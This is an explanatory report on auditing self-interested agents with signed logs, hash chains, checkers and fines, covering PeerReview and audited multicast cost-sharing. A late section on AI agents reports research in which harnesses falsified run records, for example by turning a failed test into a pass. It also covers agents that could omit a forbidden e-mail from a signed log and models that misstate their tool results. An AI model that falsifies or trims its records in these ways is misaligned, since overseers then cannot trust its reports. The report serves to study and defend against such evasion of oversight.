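# Auditing Self-Interested Agents: Signed Records, Random Checks and Rewards for Exposing False Reports

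## Self-interested agents and the reports they make

Many computer systems run on machines that belong to different owners. Internet providers carry each other's traffic, volunteers lend their processors to scientific projects, and software agents buy and sell for their users. Each owner can change the software on its own machine and may have a reason to falsify the reports the system depends on. Research on auditing such systems studies how signed records, checks, fines and rewards can make the truthful report the most profitable one. In this report, an agent is a participant that controls its own software and acts for its own benefit (older papers use the term "node"). A report by an agent is any statement it makes to the system, whether a private value, a relayed message, the result of a computation or a record of work done.

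Suppose a seller can reach a buyer only through a third agent, which relays their messages and payments. The seller asks for 100, but the relay tells the buyer the price is 120, passes 100 to the seller and keeps 20. Both buyer and seller are content because neither has seen what the other sent or received. Sometimes an agent gains more by withholding information than by lying. *Rationality and Self-Interest in Peer to Peer Networks* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2003) describes an auctioneer who asks three neighbours to spread word of a sale across a large network and then receives exactly three bids. Each neighbour wanted to win and saw no point in inviting competitors.

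Users of real systems have behaved similarly. SETI@home, a project that searches for extraterrestrial signals on volunteers' computers, ranked its volunteers on a leader board by the work they did. To rank higher, some of them altered the program to upload junk labelled as finished work, as Shneidman (2008) recounts in *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems*. The altered program then spread through websites and e-mail.

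### What ordinary mechanism design leaves out

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that ought to cover this, studies how to write the rules of a game so that players who pursue their own interests still produce the outcome the designer wants. In the textbook version, each agent has a type, meaning its private information about what it values or what things cost it, and reports that type to a centre. The centre applies a fixed rule to all the reports, announces the outcome and enforces it. Every agent trusts the centre and communicates with it directly, so an agent can manipulate only what it reports about itself.

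Most work on the computational side of the field assumes such a centre, as Feigenbaum, Schapira and Shenker (2007) note in *Distributed Algorithmic Mechanism Design*. The relay's trick doesn't fit that assumption, because only the relay hears both the seller and the buyer, and it profits from the lie. Even where a centre exists, a bid may have to pass through rival bidders' machines to reach it, and an agent that offers to do the calculation may care who wins. Agents that carry the messages and run parts of the computation are carrying out the rules that should bind them, so a dishonest one can change the rules for the others as well as misbehave under them.

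### Three kinds of action

In *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes*, Shneidman and Parkes (2004) divide an agent's observable actions into three kinds: revealing private information, passing messages and computing. This matters for audits because each kind leaves different evidence.

An agent reveals private information when it states its cost, its valuation or its spare computing power. It can lie by stating a false value, and if it gives everybody the same false value, nobody else has information that contradicts it. Shneidman compares this to a person announcing that her favourite colour is blue. Other information is only semi-private. Two networks that share a link both know it exists, so one can contradict the other's denial. Shneidman and Parkes also include a consistency condition in their definition, which requires that a single type, true or false, could explain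 all the agent's statements if it had followed the protocol. An agent that quotes a cost of 3 to one neighbour and 7 to another breaks this condition. Such equivocation gives a liar a power it would not have against a centre, which receives only one report from each agent, but it also leaves evidence, because the two neighbours can compare the reports they received.

Passing a message means forwarding what another agent sent. An agent can lie by altering the message, dropping it or inventing one. Another agent always knows part of what happened, since the sender knows what it sent and the recipient knows what arrived, but a contradiction between them does not by itself prove who lied. Shneidman shows this with three generals who must vote on whether to attack a city. Each general tells the others his vote and then repeats to each what he heard from the third. General 3 expects the attack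 to succeed but also expects it to kill his beloved horse. He can vote for retreat, which the others cannot distinguish from an honest belief that the attack would fail. Or he can vote truthfully and misreport the others' votes. If General 1 voted to attack and General 2 voted to retreat, he can tell General 1 that General 2 voted to attack and tell General 2 that General 1 voted to retreat. Generals 1 and 2 then know that something is wrong, but General 1 cannot tell whether General 2 sent different votes to him and General 3 or General 3 misreported General 2's vote.

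A computation in this scheme uses no private inputs, so any agent with the same inputs can repeat it and should get the same answer. If an agent reports a wrong result, anyone willing to redo the work can expose the lie by producing the right one. The practical obstacles are the effort of repeating the computation and the need for a complete set of inputs. False computation can also do more damage than a false statement about oneself. By definition, a computational action allows some deviation that leads to an outcome the agent could not have caused by misreporting its own type.

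### What agents want, and what a designer can promise them

An obedient agent follows the protocol even when it could gain by departing from it. Many people, for example, install the official program and never modify it. A rational agent departs from the protocol only for gain, while a malicious agent does harm even when this also harms itself. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) similarly distinguishes altruistic, rational and "Byzantine" participants, but its Byzantine class also includes broken and misconfigured machines, and agents that pursue some goal the designer failed to model.

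That last point makes the boundary less firm. The SETI@home cheats acted rationally if they valued their rank, though their behaviour seems senseless otherwise. Fines and rewards work on agents whose wants the designer has guessed correctly. They do little against an agent that wants the system to fail, such as the recording industry's trade body taking part in a network for pirated music (Shneidman's example). In *Distributed algorithmic mechanism design and network security*, Mitchell, Shoham and Teague settle for limiting the consequences of malicious behaviour rather than preventing it. Shneidman and Parkes warn that accidents, such as a crash or a lost message, can lead the system to punish an agent that did nothing wrong.

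For rational agents, a designer would most like the rules to be strategyproof, meaning that truth is an agent's best report whatever the others report. Suppose agents A and B bid for a car that is worth 10,000 to A and 8,000 to B. An obedient auctioneer runs a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. A bids 10,000, pays 8,000 and gains 2,000. A higher bid would not change the price, and a bid below 8,000 would lose the car. Had B bid 12,000, A could have won only by paying more than the car is worth to it. So A can do no better than to bid its true value, whatever B does. Write θᵢ for agent i's true type, θ′ᵢ for any false one, θ₋ᵢ for the reports of the others, f for the auctioneer's rule and uᵢ for i's utility. Strategyproofness then requires, for every combination of these types and reports:

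uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ)

Suppose instead that there is no auctioneer and B works out the result, as in an example Shneidman uses. A sends its honest bid, and B announces that B has won. A then has no bid that is best whatever B does, because B can also change the rules.

The usual fallback is an ex post Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating while the others follow the protocol, even if it knows their private information. Suppose that A and B must both send signed copies of their bids to a trusted bank, which repeats the calculation and fines B more than 8,000 for a false result. (That is the most B could gain, by taking the car for nothing.) If B follows the protocol, A can do no better than to bid 10,000. If A follows it, B can do no better than to bid 8,000 and announce the true result, and this holds even though B has read A's bid: to win honestly, B would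 have to pay 10,000 for a car worth 8,000 to it. With s* for the conduct that the protocol prescribes, s′ for any other conduct and g for the outcome that conduct leads to, the condition is:

uᵢ(g(s*ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ); θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(g(s′ᵢ, s*₋ᵢ); θᵢ)

This must hold for every agent and every combination of types. The asterisk on s*₋ᵢ means that the other agents are assumed to follow the protocol, whatever their private values.

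Shneidman and Parkes accept that, without a trusted centre, honesty may be an agent's best choice only if the others also follow the protocol. This is still a weaker requirement than that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where each agent would need to know the others' private values. They also assume that an agent with nothing to gain either way will comply. Mitchell and colleagues met the same limit in practical work on sharing the cost of a broadcast. With signatures and some added incentives, they made honesty an equilibrium among honest and selfish agents, but they could not find a scheme in which honesty was best regardless of what the others did. "Incentive-compatible" therefore always means that no agent gains by departing from truthful reporting, given stated assumptions about the other agents.

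### Signatures, hashes and the steps of an audit

The bank in the car example needs to know that the bids it holds are the ones the agents sent, and it can check this with digital signatures. Each agent keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. The agent uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone who has the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second document with the same string. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same long table by comparing the short strings. Neither tool checks whether a statement is true, so an agent can still report a false cost and sign it.

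Signatures would have stopped General 3's second plan, because he could not have forged General 2's signature on a vote to attack. They can also make a liar's own messages evidence against it. In an example from Aiyer and colleagues, an agent signs a promise to store a file with a certain hash, then answers a request for the file with signed data that does not match. Together, the two messages amount to "a signed confession". An agent's failure to send something is harder to deal with. The intended recipient can complain, but a third party cannot easily tell a fair complaint from an invented one.

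An audit scheme builds on these tools in five steps, which the dishonest relay can illustrate.

1. The agents record what they send and receive. The seller signs its price of 100, the relay signs a receipt for that price, and the relay also signs the price that it quotes to the buyer. Many designs chain the entries together with hashes, so that later changes show.
2. The bank, or a checker (an agent with the task of examining another's records), selects reports for audit. Checking everything is expensive, so the choice may be random, and it should come after the reports are in.
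3. The auditor compares. The relay's receipt shows 100 and its quote shows 120, both over the relay's own signature, and nobody has to take the seller's word for anything. Where the report is a computation, comparing means doing the work again. In the routing system of Shneidman and Parkes, an agent's neighbours repeat its calculations, and the bank asks all of them for hashes of their results.
4. The bank fines the agent whose report was false. If every lie comes to light, a fine slightly above the gain is enough, and this is what Shneidman and Parkes set for the period when traffic flows. If only some reports face an audit, the fine has to make up for the lies that get through.
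5. The bank pays a reward, or bounty, to whoever supplied the proof.

Checking is work, and a rational agent avoids work that brings it no benefit. Shneidman makes this criticism of the backup service that Aiyer and colleagues built, in which agents store each other's files. An agent may well tolerate mild cheating by a neighbour that stores its data, because if it reported the cheating, it would have to copy the data elsewhere.

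The bank only checks results that others have computed, whereas the textbook centre computes the outcome itself. The bank must still be honest, and in 2004 Shneidman and Parkes listed a bank run by the rational agents themselves as an open problem. The overhead may be manageable. Ngan, Wallach and Druschel proposed that users of a shared storage network publish auditable records of their usage, and found in simulations that auditing added little communication and scaled well to large networks.

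### What an audit can reach

The other four steps depend on the third, the comparison, which requires something to check the report against. An audit can expose a false report if it conflicts with another record or if somebody can recompute the reported value, but it cannot expose a consistent lie about a private value.

Designers can sometimes make an uncheckable report checkable. In TCP, the protocol that sets how fast computers send each other data over the Internet, the receiver acknowledges each packet and the sender adjusts its speed in response. Stefan Savage and colleagues showed in 1999 that a receiver can speed up its own downloads, and disadvantage other users, by acknowledging packets before they arrive. The sender could not detect this because only the receiver knows what has arrived. They proposed putting a random number in each packet and requiring the receiver to send it back,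 so that the sender can check each acknowledgement.

A similar check cannot catch a false report of cost. In an example that Shneidman and Parkes take from a 2002 routing scheme by Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou, Sami and Shenker, carrying other networks' traffic costs network C 1 per packet, but C declares 5. Some traffic moves to a route whose true cost is higher, and C may still gain overall from the traffic that stays. Every neighbour has recorded 5, so anyone who repeats the route calculation gets the same answer as C. The 2002 scheme removes the incentive to lie by paying each network its declared cost plus a sum that reflects how much it saves the system as a whole. Under that rule, C can do no better than to declare 1.

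## Signed records and what they prove

An audit can rely on a record only if the agent that made it cannot later disown it. Without signatures, the bank in the relay example would have only the seller's word against the relay's. The relay's signed receipt for 100 proves the seller right, even to people who trust neither agent. In *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argue that such evidence settles "he-said-she-said situations" and convinces agents that had no part in the dispute.

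Signatures also expose equivocation, where an agent makes conflicting statements to different parties. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of an agent with 10 units of storage that grants 5 to one client and 8 to another at the same time. Each grant looks proper to the client who receives it, but together the two signed grants promise 13 units, more than the agent has. Two different numbers are not always a contradiction, since a seller may honestly ask for 100 on Monday and 120 on Tuesday. The signed statements must therefore also show what they refer to and where they fall in the order of events to prove that the signer equivocated.

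Liars cannot frame an honest agent with two incompatible signed statements, because an honest agent never signs such a pair and nobody else can produce its signature while its private key is safe. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that reputation systems lack this protection, since a group of liars can jointly denounce an honest agent.

### How PeerReview works

PeerReview builds a complete audit system on this principle. An agent is "correct" if it follows the protocol and "faulty" if it does not, whether because of a bug, an intruder or the owner's greed. Every agent keeps a log of its own inputs and outputs and has a small set of checkers, called "witnesses" in the paper. Once the other agents have proof against an agent, they stop dealing with it. This is the only penalty, as the system has no bank and no fines.

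Each log entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as SEND or RECV, for a message sent or received) and some content cₖ. The agent computes a hash for the entry from these and from the hash of the entry before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins strings end to end. The chain starts from a publicly known value. Each hash includes the previous one, so hₖ depends on all the entries up to k, and changing an early entry changes every hash after it.

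The chain alone does not stop an agent from rewriting its log, since the agent can simply recompute the hashes. PeerReview therefore makes each agent hand out signed copies of its hashes as it goes along. Such a commitment (an "authenticator" in the paper) has the form

αₖ = σ(sₖ, hₖ)

where σ is the agent's signature. Whoever holds αₖ can prove that the agent had an entry k with this hash, and so can hold the agent to everything it had logged up to that point.

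Agents exchange these commitments with every message. The sender logs the message first, then attaches its previous hash, the sequence number and its signature. The recipient uses these to compute hₖ and check the signature, and discards the message if the check fails. Otherwise it logs the message together with the sender's commitment, so an agent cannot log a made-up message from a correct agent. The recipient then returns an acknowledgement containing a commitment to its own new entry. Both sides now hold proof that the other has logged the message.

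The storage lender could get round this by keeping two logs, one for each client, each internally consistent. To catch such a fork, agents forward the commitments they receive to the signer's checkers. A checker picks the commitments with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and demands all the entries between them. These entries must form one chain that passes through every hash the agent has signed, which is impossible if the agent has forked its log. The checker also searches the log for commitments from other agents and sends them to those agents' checkers, in case the audited agent withheld them to protect another agent.

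An intact log may still record bad behaviour, so the checker replays it. It starts a copy of the reference implementation, the software the agent is supposed to run, from a recent snapshot in the log. It then feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those the agent recorded, so nobody needs to write a formal description of correct behaviour. If the outputs differ, the log and the agent's commitment together prove the fault, and any other agent can repeat the test.

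An agent might also refuse to acknowledge a message or hand over its log. The agent that notices this sends the checkers a challenge, which must show that a correct agent could answer it. Two of the silent agent's own commitments are enough to demand its log, because the entries between them must exist, and the unacknowledged message is enough to demand an acknowledgment, because the agent can accept it now. The checkers pass the challenge on, and until the silent agent answers, the other agents treat it as "suspected" and can refuse to deal with it. They call an agent "exposed" only when they have proof of a fault. All agents can fetch the evidence from the checkers, so correct agents eventually reach the same conclusion.

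### A deleted entry

Suppose that the protocol requires the relay to pass on every price at once and to forward orders at the end of the day. The seller first asks for 120 and then cuts the price to 100. The relay does not tell the buyer about the cut, because it hopes to pay the seller 100 and keep the other 20. Its log now has four entries:

| Entry | Content | Hash | Who holds the relay's commitment |
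|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received from seller: price 120 | h₁ | Seller |
| 2 | Sent to buyer: price 120 | h₂ | Buyer |
| 3 | Received from seller: price now 100 | h₃ | Seller |
| 4 | Received from buyer: order at 120 | h₄ | Buyer |

A replay of this log would convict the relay, since the reference software would have sent the new price to the buyer after entry 3. The relay therefore deletes entry 3 and recomputes the hash of entry 4 so that it follows directly from entry 2:

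original: h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ 4 ‖ RECV ‖ H(c₄))

rewritten: h₄* = H(h₂ ‖ 4 ‖ RECV ‖ H(c₄))

The rewritten log passes the replay, and its hashes are consistent with one another. The jump from entry 2 to entry 4 does not prove tampering, because PeerReview allows gaps in the numbering (an agent may use timestamps, for instance). The checker detects the lie by comparing the rewritten log with the commitment that the buyer received in the acknowledgement of its order. The relay signed h₄ in that commitment, but the rewritten log gives h₄*. The seller's commitment for entry 3 shows which entry is missing.

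If the relay had deleted entry 4 instead, the other three hashes would still match, and only the buyer's commitment would show that the log once had a fourth entry. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on AI agents' logs, warns that in a bare hash chain, no later entry protects the last one. In the agents' logs, the last entry is the verdict on whether the run succeeded.

The relay might instead have refused to acknowledge the price cut. The seller would then hold no commitment for it and would have to send a challenge. The relay could either log the message late or remain under suspicion.

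### Guarantees and costs

PeerReview guarantees that if a fault affects a correct agent, even indirectly through a series of messages, every correct agent will eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one of the faulty agents involved. It also guarantees that no correct agent will ever expose another correct agent or suspect it forever. Haeberlen and colleagues require that correct agents behave deterministically, that agents can sign their messages, and that a correct agent checks each agent from time to time. They also assume that messages between correct agents get through if the sender repeats them often enough.

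A replay has to give the same outputs as the original run, so the program must be deterministic. If it uses random numbers, its owner can log the seed used to generate them, but anyone who reads the log can then predict the program's future choices. In *CSAR*, Backes, Druschel and colleagues solve this with a generator that can prove each past number correct while keeping future ones unpredictable. Producing a number took less than 20 microseconds and checking it took less than 10.

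In one test of PeerReview, an agent in a video-streaming network tried to receive the stream without forwarding it to others. When it refused to forward any data, the other agents stopped sending to it. When it forwarded data only after a challenge, it still received most of the stream in time, but it had to send more traffic than if it had cooperated. In another test, three agents in a shared e-mail system denied that a stored object existed. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer, even though the agent that had stored the object and the agent that asked for it were never online at the same time.

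The overhead depends mostly on the number of checkers. On 2007 hardware, signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each request to a file server, which matters on a local network but hardly matters over the Internet. With two checkers per server, throughput fell to about a third because each server also had to replay the work of two others, though it could postpone this to quiet periods. In the e-mail system, five checkers per agent raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

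The exchange of commitments scales badly because its traffic grows with the square of the number of checkers. If up to a tenth of the agents may be faulty, each agent needs a tenth of all the others as checkers to make sure every fault is caught. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, with that many checkers, the e-mail system could support about 130 agents on the broadband connections of the time.

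Accepting a tiny risk of failure changes this completely. Let N be the number of agents, φ the largest fraction that may be faulty and P the accepted probability that some agent has only faulty checkers. The number of checkers each agent needs is then

ψ = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ⌉

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. For 10,000 agents, a tenth of them faulty, and a risk of one in a million, the formula gives 10 checkers per agent, where certainty would take 1,000. Agents can save more by forwarding only a random selection of the commitments they receive, at the price of a small chance that a given fault escapes. With both risks at one in a million, the estimated limit for the e-mail system rose from about 130 agents to over 10,000. The saving costs honest agents nothing, because fewer checks may miss a fault but cannot create false evidence.

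### Limits of signed evidence

A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement may still be false. A faulty weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, sign the report and log it correctly. The replay will not catch the error, because the reference software takes the wind speed as an input. A checker would need another source, such as a nearby station or a satellite image, to expose it. Replay also detects only violations of the written rules. If a storage network lets its users offer any amount of space, including zero, a user who offers none and stores files on other users' machines has broken no rule.

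PeerReview can also detect only what reaches a correct agent. For example, a client might borrow storage and then ask for more without first returning what it has, which the protocol forbids. The lender knows this, but if it grants the request and keeps quiet, a third agent sees nothing wrong. Two agents that coordinate by telephone or another unsigned channel leave no trace of it in either log. The scheme therefore needs at least one correct checker for each agent.

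Silence is harder to judge than a false statement because a lost message or a slow machine looks the same as a refusal to answer. PeerReview therefore never treats silence as proof of misbehavior, and a suspected agent can end the suspicion by answering. Because logs cannot grow forever, agents eventually discard old entries, and an agent they suspected but never exposed may then become trusted again. But if agents keep their logs for several months, the suspected agent has to stay silent for about that long.

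### Receipts and logs for AI agents

In 2026 several authors applied these tools to AI agents that send e-mails, edit code or call online services. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that carries out the model's requests to use tools and usually writes the record of the run. The harness often keeps the only record, and then nobody else holds commitments to compare it with.

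In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness, then made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had correctly hashed the false record. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records can also lose content without any intent to deceive. One widely used harness, run as released, saved records that lacked some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

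Careful reading does not make up for this. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and tested three AI models. The model that was best at telling altered records from clean ones noticed about half of the alterations. Human readers, by majority vote of three, noticed 37%.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that no rule that reads only an AI agent's signed log can safely certify that the agent obeyed its policy. The log would be identical whether the agent sent only the e-mails listed or also sent a forbidden one and left it out, so the rule must give the same verdict in both cases. In their constructed example, a signed log verifies and lists three e-mails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The company still cannot be sure who sent the fourth, because a person might have sent it from the same account. A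 PeerReview-style commitment, signed by the agent for each e-mail, would settle that question as long as only the agent could use the key.

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a second record kept outside the harness. It logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with the processes that run and the files that change. A program then compares the two records to find what the harness left out and what it added. The comparison exposed all 28 falsified runs. In a later test, with the rules fixed before any runs, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

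A second record can even catch some false inputs, as in the weather-station problem. In 11 runs, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false pass, but the second record also held the test program's exit code, which shows whether the test succeeded, and this exposed the change every time. The method still depends on whoever keeps the second record. To check that party, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched.

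Some designs aim to make omissions visible from the start. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitors outside the agents that number the entries on each channel consecutively, so that a missing entry leaves a gap. The design has not yet been tested, and it covers only the channels the monitors watch. K-Veritas, described in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), logs certain kinds of action before they can take effect. A signed seal then closes the chain of entries and protects the last entry as well.

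Receipts for single calls differ mainly in who signs them. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent issues a receipt for every tool call. This catches a model's false claims about its tools, such as saying that a search returned five results when the receipt shows three. But an operator who controls that software can forge the receipts.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the service that the agent calls write and sign the record. In his protocol, Sello, the agent presents a token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and adds it to a public append-only log. The owner later searches the log for the token's receipts. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds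 of computing time, and each one takes up less than half a kilobyte.

With Sello, neither the agent nor its operator can forge the record of a call or erase it once an honest service has published it. But older limits remain. An agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts, so its owner cannot tell whether it used other services or did nothing. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. The public log can also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten will verify. Figuera suggests that owners could download the whole log or have services publish in several logs. He also admits that no service had adopted the protocol and that none yet had a reason to.

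## Mitchell and Teague's audited cost-sharing scheme

PeerReview's only penalty for an exposed agent is that the others stop dealing with it. In 2002, five years before PeerReview, John Mitchell and Vanessa Teague combined signatures with payments to give agents a financial reason to pass on accurate figures. They took an existing rule for dividing the cost of a broadcast among its viewers and asked how to run it on machines that could cheat. They describe the scheme in full in *Autonomous Nodes and Distributed Mechanisms* and summarise the result in a two-page statement with Yoav Shoham.

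### The marginal cost mechanism

A company that sends a film to many viewers over the Internet can save capacity by multicasting it. One copy travels along each link of a tree, and the machines at the branching points duplicate it. Billing is then harder because no single viewer is responsible for the cost of a shared link. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker (2001), in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, studied rules that decide who receives the film and what each viewer pays. These rules depend on what the film is worth to each viewer, which only that viewer knows.

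They wanted a strategyproof rule, so that no viewer could gain by declaring a false value. Two further properties seemed desirable. An efficient rule picks the audience for whom total value minus total link cost is highest, and a budget-balanced rule raises exactly what the links cost. Earlier work in game theory had shown that no strategyproof rule can have both. If the designer keeps efficiency, never pays people to watch and never leaves a truthful viewer worse off, essentially one rule remains, the marginal cost mechanism. A viewer i who receives the film and has declared a value of v(i) pays

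x(i) = v(i) − (W − W₋ᵢ)

W is the welfare of the best audience, meaning its total value minus the cost of the links that reach it. W₋ᵢ is what the welfare would be if viewer i had declared a value of zero. The bracket is therefore the amount viewer i adds to welfare, and the payment leaves the viewer with exactly that gain.

Working this out doesn't require collecting all the values in one place. Feigenbaum and colleagues showed that two messages per link are enough, one up the tree and one down, and that no method can use fewer. To keep the notation simple, we assume that each agent is both a viewer and the relay for the agents below it. The link above agent i has cost c(i), which the agents at both ends know.

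The upward pass starts at the tips of the tree. Each agent takes its own value, adds the figures it has received from the agents directly below it (ignoring negative ones), subtracts the cost of the link above it and sends the result up:

W(i) = v(i) + Σ max(W(j), 0) − c(i)

The sum runs over the agents j directly below i. W(i) is the welfare of the whole branch that hangs from i's link. If W(i) is negative, the branch costs more than it is worth, and nobody in it gets the film.

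In the downward pass, the source sends the total welfare to the agents directly below it. Each agent compares the figure it receives with its own W(i), keeps the lower of the two as m(i) and passes m(i) on. An agent that gets the film then pays

x(i) = max(0, v(i) − m(i))

The figure m(i) is the lowest welfare at any point between agent i and the source. If agent i values the film at no more than m(i), every branch on the route would be worth serving without that agent, and the agent pays nothing. Otherwise, the agent pays the difference between its valuation and m(i).

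### An example with two agents

Suppose the source sends the film to A over a link that costs 3, and A forwards it to B over a link that costs 1. The film is worth 2 to A and 4 to B.

B starts the upward pass by reporting W(B) = 4 − 1 = 3. A adds its own value to B's figure and subtracts the cost of its link, so W(A) = 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. Both figures are positive, so both agents get the film. The source then sends 2 back down. A keeps m(A) = 2 and passes 2 on to B. B keeps the lower of 2 and 3, so m(B) = 2. A pays 2 − 2 = 0 and B pays 4 − 2 = 2.

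A pays nothing because B's value of 4 is enough to cover both links, so the film would pass through A anyway. A's value of 2 does not cover the first link, so B must pay the missing 1 plus 1 for its own link. B pays this total of 2 for any declaration high enough to get the film. If B declares 10, then W(B) = 9 and W(A) = 8, and B again pays 10 − 8 = 2. If it declares 1, W(A) falls to −1 and neither agent gets the film.

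The two agents together pay 2 for links that cost 4, and somebody else has to make up the difference. This is a general weakness of the rule, which never raises more than the cost and often raises nothing. If three viewers share one link that costs 4, and each values the film at 4, all three watch for free, because the link would still be worth its cost if any one of them left.

### How a relay can cheat

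Strategyproofness protects the mechanism against false declarations of value. Feigenbaum and colleagues let viewers lie about what the film is worth to them, but assumed that the machines in the tree calculate and forward the figures correctly. Mitchell and Teague dropped that assumption and let every agent alter any data in any way that is computationally feasible. The following cases use the same two agents to show what this allows.

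Suppose A tells B that the downward figure is 0 instead of 2. B calculates its price as 4 − 0 = 4 and gives A the money to pass on. A forwards the 2 that the source expects and keeps the other 2. B pays 4 for a film worth 4 to it, so it has no reason to drop out. The table compares this with honest conduct and with a case in which A follows the protocol but declares a value of 0.

| | Honest | A sends B a false 0 | A declares a value of 0 |
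|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Source receives | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A's gain | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B's gain | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A's gain in the middle column comes entirely from its position as a relay. Lying about its own value would not have brought A more than 2.

A designer could block this theft by having B pay the source directly, but A could still falsify the figures it sends up. If the two values are swapped, so that the film is worth 4 to A and 2 to B, honest reports give W(B) = 1 and W(A) = 2, so A pays 2 and B pays 1. If A instead pretends that B reported 3, the figure A sends up rises to 4 + 3 − 3 = 4, and A's price falls to 4 − 4 = 0. B still pays 1 and notices nothing, while the source receives 2 less than it would under honest reports.

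A could also have reached an upward figure of 4 by declaring its own value as 6, since 6 + 1 − 3 = 4. But its price would then have been 6 − 4 = 2, the same as before. The payment rule cancels the benefit of inflating one's own value, but not the benefit of inflating somebody else's.

### The messages that convict A

Mitchell and colleagues added digital signatures to the mechanism, along with "some additional incentives" for agents to give each other accurate data. Their statement contains no details of audits, fines or rewards. The audit below is therefore an illustration of how signatures and payments can work together, with a trusted bank as the auditor.

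Return to the original values and suppose that every figure carries its sender's signature and the name of the transmission. Three messages convict A of overcharging B:

- A's upward message to the source, with the figure 2
- the source's downward message to A, also with the figure 2
- A's downward message to B, with the figure 0

The protocol required A to pass on the lower of its own 2 and the source's 2, so A's signature on a 0 proves that it broke the protocol. The source's message matters because A would have been right to pass on a 0 if it had received one. A cannot claim that it received a 0, since it would have to produce one signed by the source.

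Only B can supply the message that says 0, because A, if asked for a copy, could sign a new message with the correct figure. But B cannot tell that the figure is wrong, because it does not know A's value, and a downward figure of 0 would have been correct if A had valued the film at 0. So B needs a reason to submit its messages routinely, even when it suspects nobody.

A refund gives B a reason to submit a message. If the bank finds that A overcharged B, it can return the 2 to B out of A's fine. Whether this is enough depends on the cost of submitting a message and on how likely B thinks the check is to find an overcharge. If B thinks there is a 1% chance that A has overcharged it by 2, the expected refund is only 0.02. The bank can add a bounty from the rest of the fine. B cannot earn either payment with an invented complaint, because it cannot forge A's signature.

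The inflated upward figure needs a different audit, because it cost B nothing and there is nothing to refund. The bank can put the burden of proof on A. If A declares a value of 4, has a link that costs 3 and reports 4 upwards, its report is correct only if B sent it a 3. The bank asks A for B's signed message, and A has only a signed 1. B does not have to take part in this audit. But the proof fails if the two collude, because B could have signed a false 3 as a favour to A without paying any more for the film.

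Some of A's other inputs can also be checked. The source knows the cost of the link to A, so A cannot misstate it without contradicting the source. But A's own value is private, so the bank has to accept whatever A declares.

In both cases A stood to gain 2, so a fine slightly above 2 would remove the temptation if the bank checked every transmission.

### What Mitchell and Teague claimed

Mitchell and colleagues report that their protocol gives each agent a reason to reveal its true value and needs only a few messages between neighbours. If every agent is either obedient or rational ("honest" or "selfish" in their terms), following the protocol is an equilibrium.

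They also considered malicious agents, and write that the protocol prevents malicious behaviour "that would not reduce a node's welfare in the original model". The last column of the table shows why such behaviour is a problem. When A declares a value of 0, it still gets the film and still pays nothing, but B loses 2. A strategyproof rule ensures that A cannot gain from a false declaration, but it does not ensure that A loses, so an agent with a grudge against B could do this damage without harming itself.

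Signatures don't help against this, because A signs a consistent set of figures that a truthful agent with a value of 0 would also have signed. An added incentive could help if it left A worse off for making the false declaration. A rational agent, previously indifferent, would then have a reason to tell the truth, and a malicious one could do damage only at its own expense.

The claim does not cover agents that are willing to accept a loss to harm others. Suppose A sends the source a figure of −1. The source drops the whole branch, and both agents lose the film. A gives up its own gain of 2 to deprive B of the same amount. An audit would expose this, because no value A could declare is consistent with a −1 when B has signed a 3. But the fine only adds to a loss A had already accepted.

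Mitchell and colleagues thought a mechanism would be good enough in practice if it worked when large parts of the population are honest or selfish. They said they did not know what assumptions would allow a system both to maximise something like total network traffic and to identify and isolate malicious agents accurately.

### Why honesty is only an equilibrium

Mitchell and colleagues could not find a mechanism in which an agent's best strategy, whatever the others do, is to participate honestly and route around dishonest agents.

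The two-agent example shows part of the difficulty. Suppose B expects no audit and expects A to send it a 0 no matter what. If B truthfully declares 4, it pays 4 and gains nothing. If it declares 2 instead, then W(B) = 1 and W(A) = 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. B still gets the film but pays only 2, so it gains 2. A's message of 0 is now correct, and A has to pay 2 for its own viewing. B's lie has protected it from A's lie, and an auditor could find nothing wrong in the two agents' signed messages.

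B would have no need to lie if it could count on the bank to catch A and refund the overcharge, so its honesty depends on what it expects A and the bank to do. In the original model, by contrast, B's best choice was to declare 4 even if A declared something absurd.

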